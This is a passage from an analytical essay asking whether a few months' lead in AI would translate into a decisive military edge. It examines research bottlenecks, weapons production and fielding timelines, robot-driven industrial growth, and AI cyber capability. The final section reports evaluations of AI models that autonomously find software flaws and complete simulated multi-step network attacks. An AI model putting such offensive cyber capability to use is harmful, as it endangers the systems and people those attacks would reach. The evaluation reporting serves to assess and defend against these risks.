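By the formula used earlier, a six-month lead opens a 20-year gap in weapons technology only if the leader's weapons research runs about 41 times as fast as normal. If weapons research sped up as much as AI research, which is a very generous assumption, a six-month lead would open a gap of six months at METR's central estimate of a twofold speedup, and about 11 months at the top of the range, 2.9.

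The speed-up may keep growing. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming that AI's contribution rose from a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. If the factor keeps growing by the same proportion every six months, it will reach 41 in mid-2031. But perhaps only the part above 1 should count, since a factor of 1 means no help from AI. That part grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7, and at that rate the factor would reach 41 in mid-2028. We can't tell from two uncertain points which curve is right, or whether progress will follow either of them.

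A factor of 41 is also extreme by the standards of people who expect AI to transform the world. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years of AI progress in one year. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be about four times as fast as that.

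The slower cases could be dangerous too. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, even without an intelligence explosion, each year would bring a decade of progress. At that pace, Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of two or three years roughly holds.

The new forecasts make a very fast takeoff more plausible than it seemed in 2024. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Davidson leads to superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. By Bostrom's rule, the leader would then need to be more than a year ahead to finish its takeoff before its rival began. Most estimates put the American lead at about four to nine months, so China would be partway through its own takeoff when the United States finished. China might reach superintelligence sooner by stealing American work. The forecasters think that if an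 American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

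## Would automated research speed up weapons research as much?

Weapons research would probably speed up much less than AI research, because engineers have to test weapons physically. An AI researcher can try most ideas on a computer, but somebody has to cast a new alloy, fire a new rocket motor or lower a new sensor into the sea. AI could reduce the amount of testing and do some of it faster, so a tenfold speed-up in some fields is plausible. But for a lead of months to be worth decades of weapons research, AI would have to eliminate nearly all the time spent waiting for physical tests.

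### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose engineers on a ten-year weapons programme spend four years thinking (designing, calculating and analysing results) and six years building and testing prototypes. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks. Building and testing still take six years, so the whole programme is only about 1.7 times as fast.

The general formula is:

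overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the programme's duration that AI accelerates, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 100. Even if the thinking took no time, the speed-up would be only 1/(1 − *p*), or about 1.7. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same idea to people working with AI and traces it to a 1967 result by the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. He showed that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run one step at a time.

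The table assumes that AI makes its share of the work 100 times faster. The last column uses the earlier formula for the gap in weapons technology.

| Share of the programme that AI accelerates | Time for a ten-year programme | Overall speed-up | Gap opened by a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 years | 1.7 | 4 months |
| 70% | 3.1 years | 3.3 | 1.1 years |
| 90% | 13 months | 9.2 | 4.1 years |
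| 98% | 3.6 months | 34 | 16 years |
| 99% | 2.4 months | 50 | 25 years |

AI would have to accelerate about 98.5% of a weapons programme to reach the factor of 41 needed to turn a six-month lead into a 20-year gap. That would leave less than two months of a ten-year programme for all the work AI couldn't speed up. The share AI could actually accelerate is unknown and surely varies between programmes. Software for coordinating existing drones might be near the bottom of the table, and a new jet engine near the top.

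### The case for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They start with a standard economic model:

rate of progress = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4

*S* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the level of technology so far and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 68%, and the −2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In this model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total. That is a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for over 300 years of progress.

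This calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that, on recent trends, the same money could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little more than a year, but adds that they would still have to run experiments and collect data. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but answer that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, including in materials science and robotics. There would also be strong incentives to build more laboratories and run more experiments in parallel, with robots eventually doing the physical work. AI scientists could also be experts in many fields at once, which might help them notice connections that people miss.

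Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. That speed-up is larger than a six-month lead requires, but it applies to only one step in biology, and AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

To allow for physical work slowing research, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the increase in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their projections are still far higher. (They give the conservative one as ten million-fold in one place and ten billion-fold in another, but both exceed the requirement.) But the extra factor of ten is a guess, and a footnote shows how much depends on it. If AI researchers quickly finish everything they can do in parallel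 and then have to wait for experiments, ten million times as much effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a century in a decade then "no longer seems clear". Effort would also reach that level only at the end of the decade. If it grew steadily until then, progress would average about seven times the normal pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if medicine didn't advance at all. This reply works better for the economy than for weapons, because an air force that needs a better engine can't substitute advances in mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains wherever experiments are slow or expensive.

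### What intelligence cannot hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists several things that would hold back even millions of AI geniuses. Hardware and materials respond at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last, so a project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws and habits also slow work down, and physics makes some things impossible.

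Most of this applies to weapons. The air around a hypersonic missile is turbulent and extremely hot, and wind tunnels can reproduce the harshest conditions only briefly, so engineers have to test the missile in flight. Laws and habits might matter less, since a government that feared losing a race could waive safety rules and environmental reviews.

Amodei is nevertheless optimistic about biology, where he thinks major discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. They were mostly missing an idea. If weapons research contains overlooked ideas like this, AI could find many of them at once.

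He expects AI to be heavily constrained at first and then to find ways around the constraints, for example by inventing new kinds of experiments. But his essay covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and a country with a six-month lead would have it at the start of that period, when the constraints were tightest. The lead would be worth more if the country could keep it for several years, until research had sped up.

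The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. The main reason, which they restate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

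Testing is one such limit. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn from the failures. This takes time, and people are reluctant to be test subjects. Narayanan points out in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology* that self-driving cars took decades.

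An army can learn faster than a car company because it can crash a hundred drones on a test range without hurting anyone. But it can't test them against the enemy's real defences until there is a war. The United States could build copies of Chinese radars from whatever its spies had learned, but a superintelligent engineer would have the same gaps in that information.

### Changing the tests

The formula's main weakness is that it treats testing as fixed. If simulation replaced half of the six years of building and testing in the ten-year programme, AI would accelerate 70% of the programme instead of 40%, and the overall speed-up would rise from 1.7 to 3.3. If robots also worked through nights and weekends and did the remaining three years of testing in one, the programme would take about 13 months instead of ten years, a speed-up of roughly nine times.

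AI could also save time by producing fewer failed designs, even if each test takes as long as before. If a missile normally goes through five year-long rounds of building and flying, and better designs reduce this to two, testing takes two years instead of five. A country could build all five versions at once, but only if the later ones didn't depend on lessons from the earlier ones, and it would need more test ranges and engineers.

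Simulation works best for things that resemble what people have already tested. For decades after it stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the United States maintained its warheads partly with supercomputer simulations, which scientists could check against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. They would have much less reason to trust a simulation of a radically new weapon, which is the kind a country would most want from a superintelligence.

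Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Charles Jones and others in which the steps hardest to improve hold back the whole research process. It contrasts this with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The bottleneck formula helps explain how both could be right. Each time AI takes over one half of the work it couldn't previously accelerate, the maximum speed-up doubles. If AI starts with 40% of the work, five such steps would raise the maximum from 1.7 times to about 53 times. The disagreement is largely about how long each step takes. If it takes a few weeks, physical testing would hardly protect the follower. If it takes a year or two, because somebody has to build robotic laboratories and check that the simulations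 are accurate, a six-month lead would end before the first step was complete.

Research could also become broader instead of faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a well-known answer to Amdahl's law: people often use extra computing power to do a bigger job in the same time, rather than the same job in less time. A country with millions of AI engineers might develop fifty new weapons in six years, rather than just one weapon. That would be formidable only if the country were still ahead six years later.

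### Finding submarines

With the tenfold speed-up that Pruet and colleagues imagine, undersea sensing would reach by 2040 the level that planners would otherwise expect in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years ahead of what planners expected by the end of the class's life. This implies that they expected to retire the class around 2080.

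The example has some basis in current research. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. AI can help pick this signal out of the noise and combine it with other clues. It might also help discover better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to magnetic fields but need intense cooling, so sensors made from a material that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues write that generative AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

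The signal processing could improve quickly, since AI can practise on recordings. A new superconductor would take longer. Chemists would have to make it and measure its properties, engineers would have to build it into a rugged sensor, and a navy would have to test the sensor against real submarines at different depths and in different weather. Testing it in every season would take a year, twice as long as a six-month lead.

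Physics also limits the gains from better sensors. Far from a submarine, its magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to detect it from twice as far away. A thousandfold increase in sensitivity would extend the range only tenfold, and less if natural magnetic noise drowned out the signal. A navy could use many more sensors instead, but it would have to build and lay them.

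Under the bottleneck formula, research can go ten times as fast only if AI accelerates at least 90% of it. That is conceivable for undersea sensing by the late 2030s, after years of investment in automated laboratories and sea trials, but much harder to believe in the first six months. Pruet and colleagues describe NATO's warning, in research on long-term scientific trends, that AI could disrupt the usual timescales. They don't predict that the speed-up will happen, and they think the uncertainties are too large for anyone to estimate how much the timescales would change.

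### The national laboratories

The largest American effort to speed up physical research with AI is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Doubling productivity is an ambitious goal for a government programme, but it is much smaller than a speed-up factor of 41.

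In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October, the mission had 297 first-year projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the work isn't about weapons. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). According to Nuclear Engineering International, three of the mission's 26 original challenges concern nuclear weapons development and deterrence.

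The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes a bolder aim of cutting the time to a solution for these challenges "from years to months". AI models, experiments and production would work in closed loops, with each round's results feeding into the next. Going from three years to three months, for example, would be a twelvefold speed-up. But this is a goal, and it may be hard to tell whether the laboratories reach it. The think tank IFP, in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, notes that the 26 challenges come largely from existing laboratory projects and asks for clearer goals with measurable results.

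The closest thing to a weapons result is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the National Nuclear Security Administration announced in June 2026. The agency says it used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to move the vehicle from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost (NNSA, 2026). Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, presents it as a break with the past in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026).

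Aires Tide suggests that AI can already help engineers fly a prototype sooner, though 3D printing may account for much of the time saved. Because the project is a proof of concept, it is weak evidence of how quickly NNSA could develop a complete weapon. NNSA is also investing in simulation and plans two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos.

Good measurements of AI's effect on science are scarce. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, another tenfold speed-up. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science if its accurate predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they call for large studies to find out how much.

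### Mathematics, where nothing has to be built

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that research will speed up more in fields where results are easier to check. Mathematics has a great advantage because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

AI has recently solved some famous mathematical problems. In the bottleneck formula, *p* is close to 1 for this kind of work, because nearly all of it is either thinking or checks that a computer can run. Mathematics could therefore speed up enormously even if weapons research did not.

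Pruet and colleagues' examples of advances that could upset deterrence include radar-absorbing coatings, magnetic sensors, better batteries and new ways of breaking encryption. Engineers have to test a coating against radar, and charge and discharge a battery hundreds of times. But breaking encryption is close to mathematics, and a computer can check a new attack on a cipher almost immediately by using it to decrypt a message.

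## How long would it take to build and field the new weapons?

Even if AI designed an excellent weapon on the first day of a country's lead, getting it to trained troops in large numbers would normally take years. Armies have occasionally fielded new weapons in weeks or months, nearly always by using factories, parts and weapons they already had. People who think a lead of a few months would be decisive reply that robots will build more robots, but they estimate that output would take about a year to double at first.

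### From a finished design to a usable weapon

Suppose AI designs a small jet-powered drone that Chinese air defences can't stop. A manufacturer needs moulds, jigs and machines to shape each part. It also needs engines, explosives and electronics, and a shortage of any one can hold up the whole production line. The first drones will have faults, so engineers have to fly some, find out what went wrong and correct the production process. Crews have to learn to launch and repair them. Commanders need a doctrine that sets out what the drones are for, who controls them and how they fit in with the military's existing aircraft and missiles.

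Some of this work can happen at the same time. For example, crews can train on simulators while builders finish the factory. But nobody can test production drones until the factory has made some.

The Pentagon's costliest programmes take just over 12 years on average to field a weapon, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO counts from a programme's official start until some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took 11 years on average, and another 17 expect to take about 12.5. The overall average will probably rise, because it leaves out six delayed programmes that haven't set a new date.

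These figures include years of design work that AI might shorten, so they overstate how long a finished design would take to build and field. They also cover submarines and aircraft carriers, which take much longer to build than drones. But they only count the time until the first few units are ready, and a decisive advantage would require far more units.

### What urgency can cut

Part of the delay comes from procedure. The Pentagon usually fixes its requirements years in advance and then judges each programme against them, even if the threat has changed. A frightened government could drop much of this procedure in a week, but it could do much less to shorten the time engineers need to make an unproven engine work or builders need to put up a factory.

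GAO does not divide the 12 years between the two, but its account of the Pentagon's fast track, which avoids much of the usual process and should take no more than five years, gives a rough idea. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it did so with immature technology, and many have struggled to produce anything that troops can use. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of a plane that first flew in 1972, already had mature critical technologies and reached full production within five years.

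So the Pentagon can take several years to field a weapon even with less procedure and a well-understood design. Nearly every part of an AI-designed weapon might be new, which would make the project more like the programmes that struggled. AI could avoid this by designing weapons around parts that factories already make, but those weapons would be a smaller improvement.

Rushing can also waste time. The Navy began building its Constellation frigate before the design was complete, and after years of design trouble it cut the order from 20 ships to two.

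A Pentagon reform strategy from November 2025 is more ambitious. It points to the need for a properly funded way to combine sensors, networks and weapons into a working system within 24 months of a request, using products already on the market. Even 24 months is four times as long as a six-month lead.

### The fastest cases in wartime

Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force wanted a bomb that could reach Iraqi command bunkers deep underground. Engineers filled surplus artillery barrels with explosive and added a laser-guidance kit. American planes dropped the first bomb about two weeks after the official go-ahead. But the main components already existed, and the planes dropped only two of the bombs before the war ended.

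New designs have taken longer to reach the battlefield. In 1940, an American company built the airframe of the first P-51 Mustang fighter in about four months, but the plane flew its first combat missions roughly two years after Britain ordered it. The version that could escort bombers deep into Germany arrived only at the end of 1943.

Mass production was slow even for a finished design. The B-24 bomber had already flown when Ford began building its Willow Run plant in the spring of 1941. The plant took about three years to reach its goal of one bomber an hour.

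American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled four times in four years, and about every seven months during the fastest year. The government also stopped civilian car production so that carmakers could make weapons.

Small drones are much easier to make. Ukrainian officials said the country produced around two million in 2024. If it had made 5,000 in 2022, output would have doubled nearly nine times in two years, or about once every three months. This is probably close to the fastest any country has ever expanded production of an important weapon. But Ukraine started from almost nothing, and its workshops assembled drones largely from commercial motors, cameras and circuit boards, many of them Chinese. It didn't have to create the industries that made those parts.

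Ukrainian units also change their drones constantly. They can switch to a new radio frequency or install better software within days or weeks. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, quotes the security executive Carlos Perez, who thinks Ukraine has shown how to combine AI with autonomous drones and adapt in real time, while the United States is still learning.

But the Russians adapt too. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by GPS, was very accurate when it first reached Ukraine. Russian jamming later cut its success rate to below 10%, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that leaked in 2024. In 2024, Russian units also began using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Ukrainian units had their own within about a year.

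If a country with a short lead uses a new weapon as soon as it has a few hundred, the enemy can study the wreckage and start looking for a defence. But if the country waits until it has a hundred thousand, much of its lead may be gone.

### Robots that build robots

More radically, supporters of the claim argue that robots could end the shortage of workers that keeps a country from simply doubling its factories today. Once robots can do all the work, factories can make their own workers, and those robots can build more factories. Researchers call the resulting surge in production an *industrial explosion*.

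In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but it will take years to make millions of humanoid robots after somebody perfects one.

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that more productive workers could raise output about twofold, better organised firms threefold, and office workers moving into manual jobs twofold. Together, these would produce a one-off gain of around tenfold.

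A tenfold gain would transform a war effort, but a country seems unlikely to achieve it within months. Office workers would have to move and learn new jobs. Building ten times as many drones would also require roughly ten times as many motors and batteries, however well the assemblers worked.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the number of robots could double. The value that American factories add each year equals about half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests that factories devoted to making more factories could double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

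Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen the estimate to about a year because the robots would soon need new factories, which usually take one to two years to build. They call their work a rough research note, and one passage in the appendix gives "a few years" instead.

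*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and most of the output was reinvested. Production would double about once a year, or in less than two years after allowing for construction delays. The calculation assumes no new technology, so better machines could make growth faster.

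However, this is the pace of an already automated economy. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, partly because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production would grow much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

### A thousandfold in six months

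Suppose a country can make 10,000 advanced drones a year and wants to make ten million a year. This thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To reach that rate in six months, it would have to double its output about every 18 days. At one doubling a year, it would need about ten years.

The doublings would probably speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how costs have fallen in other industries and concluded that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. For the economy as a whole, the historical figure is three doublings. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in robots would take under these assumptions.

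| Growth rate doubles after | Thousandfold increase if the first doubling takes one year | Thousandfold increase if the first doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling of output | 2 years | 4 years |
| Every 3 doublings | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Every 5 doublings | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Never | 10 years | 20 years |

Even in the fastest case, a six-month lead would end before the first doubling was complete.

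Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They base this on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. To increase its robots a thousandfold in six months, a country would need machines that reproduced more than twice as fast as rats. With the historical figure of three, robots would double that quickly only after their numbers had grown several thousandfold.

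Superintelligence might avoid years of industrial growth by inventing very small self-copying machines, a possibility Davidson and Hadshar mention. No such machines exist, so somebody would still have to build and test the first ones.

The other way is to convert existing factories. If a country raises the share of its industry devoted to weapons from 2% to 40%, it can make 20 times as many weapons without its industry growing overall. Robots would help, because a general-purpose robot could switch from making cars to making drones as soon as AI had worked out the new instructions. A country that had already filled its factories with such robots might be able to exploit a short lead in AI. But it would have spent years preparing, and its rival could have done the same.

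### China's head start in manufacturing

A head start in an industrial explosion would be valuable if it were long enough. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. By the same calculation, a six-month head start gives it only 1.4 times as much.

China's larger manufacturing base could outweigh a six-month American lead in automating industry. China accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing, and the United States for about 17%. If both countries' industries doubled every year once automated, and the United States began six months earlier, American industry would still be smaller than Chinese industry when China began. The United States would need a head start of nine or ten months to draw level.

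This comparison is rough. Much of China's output consists of goods like clothes and furniture, and the United States has rich allies with large industries. China's shortage of AI chips might also limit how many robots it could control. But China also has an advantage in robots, since its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that many countries depend heavily on Chinese companies for important drone and robot parts, which China could withhold in a crisis.

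A country could therefore be first to develop superintelligence and still have fewer weapons. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could reach AGI later but still achieve industrial dominance first. Such states might, for example, find it easier to override local objections to new power stations and factories.

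*Against racing to AGI* suggests that a country may be unable to turn better AI into enough weapons before its rival catches up, if military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics continues to lag behind other kinds of AI. This seems right for a war of attrition like the one in Ukraine, but it would be wrong if a few superb weapons could destroy the rival's forces or leadership in a single strike.

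Hendrycks and colleagues, who take superweapons seriously, imagine superintelligence showing a country how to build a comprehensive missile defence. They concede that how fast the country could build it may still depend on the industry it already has.

### Learning to use the weapons

Producing a new weapon doesn't mean that forces can use it. The US Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on augmented-reality headsets for close combat. It has produced thousands of them, but GAO reports that the programme has yet to deliver an operational capability.

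The country that invents a weapon may not be the first to learn how to fight with it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of tanks, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany adopted more systematically and used better in the Second.

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. Many of the other experts they interviewed also thought adoption would be decisive. One said officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. Pruet and colleagues therefore want commanders and troops to experiment with AI themselves.

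The Cipher Brief goes further and calls an American lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It doesn't support the figure with measurements, and Ukraine shows that an army at war can move much faster. But the obstacles it describes are real. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who can authorise what, and they have to work with older equipment not designed for AI.

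The largest models are also hard to put into weapons. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. A company could shrink a model to run on a drone's own chip, but the smaller model would probably lose some of the original's ability.

A government may not have full use of its country's best AI. Anthropic was the first company to put leading models on classified American networks, but it then refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks with the Pentagon broke down, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

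AI could help a military absorb new weapons faster. It could train each soldier individually, run thousands of simulated battles to test a new doctrine, and rewrite old software to work with the weapons. Fully autonomous drones would need fewer trained crews. Commanders would still have to decide how far to trust machines that could kill friendly troops by mistake, and they would probably want to see exercises with real equipment first.

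### Is "weeks, not years" realistic?

Anthropic's claim that governments can field new AI abilities in weeks is more realistic for some abilities than for others. The company notes that the Chinese military is already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but it doesn't say how long the military took to get them working.

A country could plausibly field better targeting software within a few months if it already has thousands of drones with good enough cameras and chips. Programmers can prepare an update, test it on a range for a week or two and send it to units that already know how to fly the drones. Better swarm coordination could arrive almost as quickly if the drones can already communicate with each other. Finding software vulnerabilities might be faster still because it doesn't require a weapons factory.

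Some military software takes far longer. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites, and in late 2025 its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found that the developers didn't listen enough to the people who would use the system, so unsolved problems accumulated. AI could write the code much faster, but a mistake could disrupt navigation around the world, so the Air Force would want to test the system thoroughly before relying on it.

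A quick software update could still be very valuable. Suppose a country has 100,000 drones, and new software raises the share that hit their targets from 20% to 60%. Within a few weeks, and without building anything, the country gets as many hits as it would have got from 300,000 drones with the old software. But even perfect targeting would give it only five times its original number of hits, because the share can't exceed 100%. New software also couldn't make the drones fly farther or carry a bigger warhead.

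## Could cyberattack give the advantage without factories?

A lead of a few months is more likely to matter in cyberattack than anywhere else, because a country can copy a hacking tool in seconds and use it the same day. In 2026, Chinese models took roughly three to seven months to match the best American ones. A country with that lead could steal a great deal and might paralyse parts of its rival's forces for hours or days. Shutting down the rival's whole military and keeping it down would be far harder.

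In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner relies more heavily on hacking when the lead is shorter. With a lead of years, he describes hacking that cripples "much of" an adversary's forces, alongside robot armies, drones and new weapons. His claim about a lead of months is more tentative, and it requires hacking to "shut down" whole militaries with little other help. He doesn't say which systems the attack would reach or how long they would stay disabled.

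### What AI could do by 2026

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. Few people had the skill to find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, which limited how many targets even a rich government could attack at once.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do both with almost no human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

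Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software first. In June it gave access to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model on the 32-step simulated attack it also used on Kimi K3. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. These systems are closer to military equipment than office computers are. AI can also work very fast. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, while an expert might have needed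 12 hours.

### How quickly others caught up

OpenAI caught up within weeks. Its GPT-5.5, also released in April, was the second model to complete the 32-step attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Chinese companies took longer, and their delay is the most direct measure available of how long the American lead lasted.

| Ability | American model | Chinese model that matched it | Delay |
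|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on a network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Completing the 32-step attack at least once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | about 3 months |
| Writing working exploits | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | about 4 months |

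The first two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The third row understates the American lead because, according to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the attack only once, whereas the best American models did so in six or seven out of ten attempts.

The last row rests on tests that Anthropic staff ran on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in their tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for stricter controls, so it has a motive to warn of the danger.

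By then the Americans had newer models, which GLM-5.3 hadn't matched. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. This was the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

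Z.ai closed much of the gap without training a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over the two-month-older GLM-5.2 to later stages of training. The company let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). China may therefore find it easier to catch up in hacking than in AI generally. CAISI found weak evidence of this in GLM-5.2, which matched a six-month-old American model overall but matched a four-month-old one at hacking.

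Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, so almost five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the day anyone could download a similar model. Anthropic had already used its own model for some weeks before announcing it. A government that built such a model in secret might get a longer lead, since rivals couldn't distil it and might not know they needed to hurry.

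In this case, the Chinese government knew about the threat. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that endangered the country's infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

### From a flaw to a disabled army

An attacker who knows of a flaw in an air-defence computer still has to reach that computer, get in unnoticed, work out which functions matter and disable them at the right moment. The attacker also has to do this to hundreds of other systems on the same day.

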